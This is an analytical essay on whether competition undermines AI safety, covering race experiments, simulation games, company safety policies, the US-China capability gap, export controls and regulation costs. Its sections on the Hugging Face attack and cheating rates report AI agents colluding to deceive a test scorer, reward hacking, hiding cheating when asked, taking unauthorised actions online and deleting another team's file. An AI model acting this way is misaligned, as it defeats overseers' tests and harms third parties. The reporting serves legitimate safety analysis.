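The paper's main findings come from exploratory analysis, which the researchers had not planned in advance. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so and when they were behind, and less often when they were ahead. Those who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later. Exploratory findings need extra caution because searching through many possible patterns will turn up some by chance.

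The evidence that players copy a rival is stronger than the evidence that falling behind affects their choices. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were in an average position, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would turn a 50 percent chance of switching into about 65 percent. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

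After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. One likely reason is that players got ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders included many habitual risk-takers.

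The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Testing that would require a comparison group whose members developed the same technology without one. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a real developer's risks can harm others. This hazard externality gives real developers a further reason to take risks. But companies and governments also have safety staff, reputations and laws to consider, and they make decisions over months. Players saw each other's choices after every round, while a company may not learn for a long time that a competitor has cut its testing. The finding that one competitor's carelessness encourages another's is the most likely to apply outside the experiment, and it is a reason to make careful conduct visible too.

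### Simulation games

Role-playing games allow a wider range of choices. In Intelligence Rising, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then decides what happens, including how safe an advanced AI system turns out to be.

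*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The game's three senior facilitators each listed the lessons and patterns they remembered, with the help of notes on 17 of the games. A colleague who had not run any of the games then helped them group their answers.

They reported that company teams generally ended up in a race and stressed safety when talking to governments, but often gave it low priority in private. Teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves. Cooperation usually required a government to step in, and deception was common even after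 teams had agreed to slow down.

The experience made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI. Contrary to the usual argument for a national lead, they also became more willing to accept China "winning" a race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, so their expectations may have shaped the results. The game also starts from race-like conditions, and many players came from groups already interested in AI risk. It is therefore poor evidence of how often real companies would race, but it is more useful for finding moves that simple mathematical models leave out, such as stealing a rival's lead or reassuring regulators while cutting safety work.

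### Promises that depend on competitors

Some companies' safety rules take competition into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, let the company relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar provision. It also committed Anthropic to pressing the US government for regulation if the company lowered its safeguards.

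The reasoning behind these clauses is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company protects fewer people by refusing. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because every poorly controlled system adds a danger of its own. The clauses could also spread looser rules from company to company, like the copying in the experiment, if one careless company gives a second a reason to loosen its rules and the second then does the same for a third.

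In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if it did not have adequate safeguards ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that such a commitment made little sense for one company while competitors pressed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promised a delay only if it both considered itself the leader and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. The change is strong evidence that competition affects what companies are willing to promise, but weaker evidence about how safe their models are, since a company can loosen a promise and still take the same precautions.

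OpenAI's rules moved the other way later in the year. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was revising its framework because its Astra model was close to a critical level of cyberattack ability. Its new monitoring increased its use of computing power by about 20 percent, a large safety tax for a company to accept when no law requires it. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the critical level under the framework and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

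Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be "safety cases", the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI described that standard as an aspiration and was still working on a framework for it.

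According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary by the news site ai-today.org, OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and it argued for shared rules. Anthropic also showed restraint by postponing a training run. So competition does not stop companies from taking precautions that can set them back, although OpenAI tightened its rules only after its models had caused a public scandal.

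### What departing employees say

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, but considered current models low-risk.

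By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its team that assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

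Employees who leave may know things that outsiders do not, and two senior safety employees criticising their companies within weeks of each other is a warning sign. But unhappy employees are more likely to resign than satisfied ones, so those who leave are not a fair sample of staff opinion. A broken safety culture could also come from bad management or overconfidence, which a company without competitors might have too.

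### Did competition cause the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 of the agents isolated from one another. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

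Developers train AI models by rewarding them for good results, and a model can learn to get the reward without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated. Among those that had seen an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34 percent did. The experiments did not involve competition between companies.

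Similar failures have occurred in government tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when Britain's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks. Most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents using the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online in another British evaluation. A government institute does not compete to bring products to market, but the companies trained these models during a commercial race, so the tests do not rule out competition as a cause.

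Competition more plausibly explains OpenAI's failure to stop the agents. The New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal warnings and that the company expanded its monitoring only after the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, linked the incident to new work on securing the company's research environments.

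So far, the evidence that competition was to blame is circumstantial, and ordinary error would also explain these facts. Executives may have thought the warnings were exaggerated, or the engineers may have trusted a closed test environment too much. A company with no competitors could also skimp on monitoring to save money. Good evidence that competition was the cause would include a record of managers rejecting a known remedy to release a model before a rival did. California's lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal such records.

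### Are trailing developers less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* predicts that a competitor that knows it is behind will take fewer precautions. If that is true of AI companies, those with weaker models should have worse safety records. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results that allow a rough comparison. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table gives selected results from Gray Swan and Faisal.

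| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 percent |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 percent each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 percent |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 percent |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6 to 44.1 percent |
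| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 percent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 percent |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest scores, which at first sight supports the prediction. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

But Google does not fit the pattern. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* ranked its Gemini 4 Argon first for ability in October, ahead of the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, while Grok 4.7 came sixth. Cheating scores for Google's models also range from 8 to almost 63 percent, although the company's competitive position is the same for all of them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated much less than its older Opus 5. A model's age and type clearly affect how much it cheats, and the weaker developers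 in the comparison may just have older methods.

Money is another confounding factor because it could affect both a company's competitive position and its safety. A rich company can afford better models and more safety staff. By Parmy Olson's count, xAI has far fewer safety staff than OpenAI. That could reflect the pressure of being behind, a smaller budget or the owner's opinion of AI risk, and comparing finished models cannot separate these explanations. Following the same company as it gained or lost ground would be a better test.

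The ranking also depends on what evaluators measure. Google's newest models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent with hidden instructions. But FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports an earlier comparison of safeguards against misuse that favoured Anthropic and OpenAI, as the cheating test did. Their models withstood the attacks, while attackers broke the safeguards on xAI's and Google's models for less than $300 each.

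Small changes in wording can matter even more. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra that a test would measure its own ability at chess. Astra secretly used a chess program in all 20 attempts. When Hoang added that "your own ability" meant Astra's own thinking, it used the program in none of five attempts. Gray Swan's margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Opus 5.5. Gray Swan pays for its public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

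### Competing to be safer

Competition might also improve safety. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure can cause a "race to the bottom", but he thinks the "race to the top" he wants Anthropic to lead is a powerful counterweight. Companies can copy practices that attract staff or win customers, and adopt safety methods that a competitor publishes. He says people underestimate this effect because it happens informally.

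His evidence comes from Anthropic's recruits, but he does not name the practices that other companies copied after hearing from them. He also has an interest in showing that Anthropic's presence makes the industry safer. At least one practice did spread. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. But governments were asking for such policies at the same time, so competition for staff and customers may have played only a small part.

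FAR.AI's results suggest that companies do not automatically copy each other's effective safeguards. Alongside its comparison of four models, the group published a minimum standard for safeguards that included only defences at least one developer already used. If companies quickly copied whatever worked, there would be little need for such a standard, and two of the four models would probably have been harder to break.

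Public tests could make competition more useful for safety, because a business choosing an AI agent can now see which ones cheat less. That gives developers a reason to fix faults that show up in finished products. It gives them less reason to improve precautions inside the company, such as monitoring unreleased models, because customers cannot easily check them. Such precautions failed in the Hugging Face attack.

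## How large the lead is and how much safety it can buy

A country can slow its AI companies and stay in front only if it is already far enough ahead. In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from a couple of weeks to a year, partly because the lead changed during the year and partly because the estimates measure different things.

### What the estimates compare

Most estimates of the lead compare publicly available models. Evaluators test American and Chinese models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and work out how long ago American models first reached the level of the best Chinese models today.

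The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every frontier model by this measure from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The gap between American and Chinese models was widest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat the March 2023 version of GPT-4. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open-weight models with closed ones, which roughly indicates the national gap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

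The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) keeps some of its tests private so that developers cannot train for them. In April, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Later that month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in a test of website coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release upset estimates that America led by six to 12 months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thought the gap had shrunk to weeks. The newsletter Interconnects suggested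 three to five months, and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six.

Two newer estimates cover Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its general ability, and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) measured its skill at cyberattacks.

| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
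| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall and 4 on cyberattack, going by release dates |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models on cyberattack, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, and broadly the same in December |
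| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | About 3 months |

### Why they differ

The choice of tests can change the estimated lead by months. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about two months behind, compared with eight on CAISI's. On one mathematics test, V4 Pro scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent, so the test showed little difference between them. On a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

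Easy tests also make percentage gaps look small. Stanford University's AI Index 2026 found a 2.7 percent gap between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global (2026). The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports Bloomberg Intelligence's 6 percent figure for June. Neither percentage shows how long China would need to catch up.

The apparent size of the lead can change within weeks when a test gets harder. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook GPT-6 Astra in October on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. At the end of the month, Artificial Analysis added more realistic software and research tasks and more private questions. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro then fell from fourth in the world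 to twelfth, with 47 points to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. He considers the new tests fairer and thinks the United States is pulling away again.

Evaluators also have to convert differences in scores into months. Suppose the best American model scores 100 in January and a new one scores 120 in June, and a Chinese model scores 110 in September. Counting from the weaker American model puts China eight months behind, and counting from the stronger one puts it three months behind. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of five and a half months. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers fitted lines, the method CAISI uses. Raschka counts from the first American model that was at least as good as the Chinese one, which tends to give a shorter gap.

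The speed of progress also affects how much a month of lead is worth. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average gap of eight points between closed and open-weight models in early 2026 would equal a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of only four. One explanation is that American models improved unusually fast in that period, so each month of lead amounted to more points, as Mowshowitz also suggests.

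The measured gap depends on the date because progress comes in jumps, when developers release new models. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because 29 days had passed. Headlines about China catching up tend to appear just after a Chinese release, when the gap is smallest.

All these figures leave out models that companies have not released. One forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap in spring 2026 at under two months by release dates, but at about six months after allowing for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic already had internally in February. Unreleased models matter most for safety, because companies use them in research and they caused the Hugging Face attack. But Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders know little about either side's.

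The gap also depends on the task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

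The size of the lead also differs when measured by resources or use. The Stanford index counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, and $285.9 billion of private investment in the United States. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, which scored only two points lower on the index. China is stronger in adoption. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the American think tank CNAS, puts Chinese models three to 12 months behind in ability but as much as 17 times cheaper than similar American ones. A lead in spending or customers does not necessarily give a country time to spare for safety.

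For public models, the more careful estimates since spring 2026 mostly fall between three and eight months.

### Spending an eight-month lead

Suppose the lead is eight months, at the top of that range, and China keeps its pace whatever the United States does. If L is the lead in months and s is the American speed as a fraction of full speed, the gap shrinks by 1 − s months every month. Therefore:

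- time until the countries are level = L / (1 − s)
- total delay to American AI = (1 − s) × L / (1 − s) = L

| American speed | Months until level | Progress in that time, in months at full speed | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | 8 | 0 | 8 months |
| Half speed | 16 | 8 | 8 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 32 | 24 | 8 months |

A gentle slowdown lasts longer than a pause but delays AI development no more overall. The choice affects which models researchers can study in the extra time. A pause today gives them eight more months with today's models, while developing at half speed spreads that time over several generations of models. The country could also wait and pause when its models became more dangerous, if it still had the lead by then.

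American restraint also cannot delay a Chinese system. If American companies would reach a dangerous level of ability in 12 months, Chinese companies would reach it in 20. The United States could use the eight months in between to make its own systems safer, but the Chinese systems would still arrive in month 20.

A cautious government would not use up the whole lead, since its estimate of the lead's size might be wrong. If it kept three months in reserve, it could pause development for five months or slow it to half speed for ten.

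In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts later danger by almost two-thirds. At that rate, eight extra months would cut the danger from American systems by almost half, five months by about a third, and three months by about a fifth. But Gan assumed the rate for illustration. If researchers need a decade to learn how to control superintelligence, as some critics of Amodei's plan fear, eight months would achieve little directly.

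### If China learns from American models

China's pace probably depends on America's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They distinguish the progress China makes with its own chips, staff and data from the progress that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, copied answers, purchased training material, espionage, returning employees, and the use of American models in research.

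A simple extension of the arithmetic shows why this matters. Let h be the homegrown share of China's progress, and suppose the rest rises and falls with American speed:

- Chinese speed = h + (1 − h) × s
- time until the countries are level = L / (h × (1 − s))
- total delay to American AI = L / h

If two-thirds of Chinese progress is homegrown, an eight-month lead allows America to pause for 12 months or work at half speed for 24. If only half is homegrown, the pause can last 16 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if America stopped, which implies that between one-third and two-thirds of Chinese progress is homegrown.

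If American companies paused development, these figures would probably be too high. The best existing American models would still be ahead of China's, so Chinese developers could go on learning from them until they caught up. American companies could limit this by not releasing their strongest models, but they would lose sales.

### Distillation, theft and published research

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, often about programming or reasoning, and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, and it avoids some of the expense of working out how to produce such answers. Developers often distil their own models, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

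*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology policy group SCSP, collects Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies. Anthropic says they had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. Many Chinese users reach American models through "transfer stations", relay services that hide where a request comes from. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly moved almost half of its traffic to that model within a day.

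Nobody has independently checked these counts, and they do not show how much the copying helped. Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to people linked to Alibaba and about 3.4 million to Moonshot, yet Moonshot made the strongest Chinese model. The figures are minimums for different periods, but they suggest the amount of copying is a poor guide to progress. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmarks cannot separate those advances from the effects of distillation.

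A better test came when Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes two quiet months for Chinese AI afterwards, which many took as proof that Chinese developers relied on copying. Kimi K3.1 Pro then appeared in October and was clearly better than Kimi K3. He sees this as evidence against the theory, and Moonshot credits Kimi K3's progress to its own technical designs. But K3.1 Pro is the older model with further training, and Moonshot could have used answers it had collected before the defences improved. We would learn more from a new Chinese model trained from scratch under the tighter defences.

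Theft of a model's weights would shorten the lead far more abruptly than distillation, which produces only an imitation. A thief gets the model itself and can remove its safeguards. If China stole the best American model two months into a pause, the remaining six months of lead in that model would disappear immediately. China would still need chips to run it, and would not necessarily know how to build the next one. But a stolen model that was good at AI research could help China build its successor, so security becomes more important as recursive self-improvement advances.

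Published research is harder to restrict because the United States also benefits from it. China produced 41 percent of top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford index, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that well-known American developers build products on Chinese open models. If both countries published less, both the leader and the follower would lose useful ideas. The case for secrecy is strongest for the few methods that contribute most to dangerous abilities.

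### Export controls

Export controls are meant to lengthen the lead by slowing China's own AI progress. With fewer advanced chips, a company has to train smaller models or spend longer training them, run fewer experiments, and serve fewer customers. The shortage slows a company more if AI systems do more of its research, because those systems also need chips to run.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's licence requirement for five countries, including Malaysia, exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that an unapproved designer's chips fall outside the controls. Without that change, Chinese companies might be able to order advanced chips from foreign factories.

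The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips in foreign data centres. If a company releases models at regular intervals, its latest model is on average half an interval old. Lengthening the interval from six months to 12 would therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the pressure on chips and distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

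Both are forecasts, and they assume strict enforcement. Smugglers may still get chips into China, officials may grant licences, and the administration has allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. Congress may tighten the controls further. On 3 December it was considering stricter chip limits in the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

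Critics of export controls argue that they speed up Chinese chip-making. A company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, which then has more money for research and more customers to find faults in its products. Chip shortages also give companies a reason to use computing power more efficiently. 祁 attributes much of China's progress over the past two years to better algorithms and cheaper training, which let Chinese companies build models close to American ones with far less computing power.

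However, the Chinese government was already funding a domestic chip industry and would have reason to continue even if the United States dropped the controls. Limits on chip-making tools also make it harder for Huawei's manufacturers to meet the extra demand.

The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period. Suppose controls slow Chinese AI by six months during the next three years, but help China make enough of its own advanced chips by 2032 instead of 2035. The controls would help if the most dangerous period came in 2028, but could hurt if it came in 2033. People who expect superintelligence soon therefore have more reason to support controls, provided the United States uses the extra months.

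### Would the leader use the time?

There is little evidence that leaders use their lead to improve safety. Volunteers in the race experiment took somewhat fewer risks when they were ahead, and Anthropic has delayed a training run. But the US government has not slowed its AI companies, and during the Second World War it continued the Manhattan Project at full speed after learning how little Germany had achieved.

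The autumn of 2026 provided a small test, and a more comfortable national lead did not make American companies slow down together. 佘 notes that between late July and late October, Chinese developers released only their faster and cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released one leading model after another and called for a slowdown in frontier AI. But the companies had probably started work on those models much earlier, and each had American competitors to worry about.

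A law could make a promise to slow down later more credible by setting the conditions in advance. For example, it could require every American frontier developer to move a fixed share of its computing power to safety research once models reached a certain level of ability. The requirement would apply only while the lead was more than three months, and embedded evaluators would check that companies complied. Congress could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so in public.

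Such a law would give companies a reason to exaggerate China's progress, since a smaller measured lead would free them from the limit. They could promote tests on which Chinese models do well, like those that made DeepSeek V4 Pro look two months behind instead of eight. CAISI guards against this by choosing its benchmarks before it sees the results. To measure the lead that the law depends on, it would also need access to unreleased American models and intelligence about Chinese ones.

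## Whether safety rules cost a country its lead

Opponents of safety rules often argue that the rules would help China catch up. In August 2026 David Sacks wrote that an AI regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China", according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026). The United States would lose its lead this way only if the rules slowed American developers by a large amount relative to that lead and China kept up its own pace.

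The argument that safety rules would end a country's lead depends on how much the rules slow development. Suppose the American lead is six months, near the middle of recent estimates. A rule that slowed American development by 1 percent would take 50 years to erase that lead, one that slowed it by 10 percent would take five years, and one that slowed it by half would take one year.

### What disclosure and reporting cost

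The available cost estimates are rough forecasts from before the state laws took effect. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the largest models report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that industry groups called that far too low, and that one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 per company a year.

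Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, then asked three chatbots to estimate the work, and their estimates ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. He used a similar method for New York's RAISE Act in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. He used a draft of the act that required regular outside audits, which the final law does not.

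The estimate of 2,810 hours is a chatbot's guess and therefore poor evidence, but even a very large error would not change the conclusion. At a generous $1,000 an hour, compliance would cost $2.8 million. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August. At that rate, the company would take in $2.8 million in about 23 minutes. Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, compliance would cost less than two days' revenue.

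Laws that cover far more businesses have much higher total costs. California's privacy rules on risk assessments and automated decisions could apply to more than 52,000 companies, and the state's economists expected them to cost about $1 billion in the first year.

The European Union's rules require more than disclosure, but large companies can probably afford them too. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that five full-time employees would need three months to make one model comply with an early draft. The EU later wrote a code of practice that developers can follow to meet their duties under the Act. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged even its most intensive requirements mostly feasible for big companies. Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others chose to sign the code, and the RAISE Act's sponsors cited this as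 proof that their own bill was workable (Gounardes, *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025).

These figures mostly cover staff time. Safety measures can cost much more. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, raised its use of computing power by about 20 percent. A law requiring such monitoring would be a real burden on a reluctant company but would add no cost for one that already did it.

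### What delay costs

The rules that most threaten a country's lead are those that make developers wait, because a lead is measured in time. California's law leaves out most such requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, that bill would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely.

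Requiring approval before release would delay products more than research. If each review took two months, every new model would reach customers two months late, but the delay would not grow with each model, because the company could use the finished model to develop the next one during the review. Making companies wait before using a model for research would be more serious, because it would slow work on every later model.

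| Duty | Main cost to the developer | Effect on a six-month lead if China keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing plans and reporting incidents | Probably a few million dollars a year at most | Too small to measure |
| Two-month review before release | Later sales of each new model | The gap between public models shrinks by two months, and the gap in research by less |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research | Slower research on each later model | Shrinks by two to five months, on the AI Futures Project's forecasts |
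| Speed limit that delays AI by a year | Most capability research | China overtakes |

Sacks's warning about queues applies to the second of these duties. If developers submitted ten models a month and the regulator could examine eight, 24 models would be waiting after a year, and a new one would wait three months. A legal deadline would prevent this, but an overworked regulator might then approve models it had barely examined.

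One bill before Congress would ban the deployment of advanced models unless their developers took part in a federal testing programme. The minimum penalty would be $1 million a day. A year of fines at that rate would take less than 0.6 percent of Anthropic's revenue, though Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* says the penalty would hurt even the largest companies. A long wait for testing could cost Anthropic far more than the fines.

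### The United States, Europe and China

American developers have worked under California's law since January 2026, and it has not visibly held them back. Anthropic's revenue rate in August was more than seven times what it was at the end of 2025, and American companies still have the best public models. This evidence makes a crippling effect very unlikely but can't rule out a small one. The law covers all the leading American developers, so there is no similar group for comparison, and fast-growing demand for AI coding tools could have hidden a small effect. The law also mostly requires things the leading companies already did, so their success under it is weak evidence of how tougher rules would affect them.

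American AI companies pulled ahead of European ones years before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, although many people take Europe's stricter rules and weaker developers as a warning. The duties also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so they do not put European developers at a particular disadvantage at home. Europe has less venture capital, and differences in language and national law divide its market. European companies also paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the European Commission on competitiveness. Older European laws, especially on privacy, may still have contributed to the lag.

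China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Its models must not produce content that the government considers subversive. Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated material, and Kahn notes that China's labelling rules are stricter than America's.

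Chinese companies therefore need a kind of approval before release that American companies do not. Yet the gap between the two countries' models was widest in early 2024, after the rules began, and has narrowed since. A country can evidently require checks before release and still progress quickly. However, a follower can copy the leader, and China's rules mainly control the content that models produce for the Chinese public. They don't apply to models that companies develop but don't offer to that public. Sacks could still be right that China would reject limits on training or internal use like those Amodei proposes.

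### Evidence from other industries

Studies of other industries can more convincingly separate the effect of a rule from other differences between countries. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, examined France, where many more labour rules apply to companies once they have 50 employees. Companies just below that threshold were less likely to respond to new demand by innovating, apparently because they wanted to stay small. The paper estimated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by about 5 percent, mostly by discouraging minor improvements.

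Privacy law had a larger effect on phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, and that new app releases fell by half. Many of the developers were small, whereas the American frontier laws put their heaviest duties on companies with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

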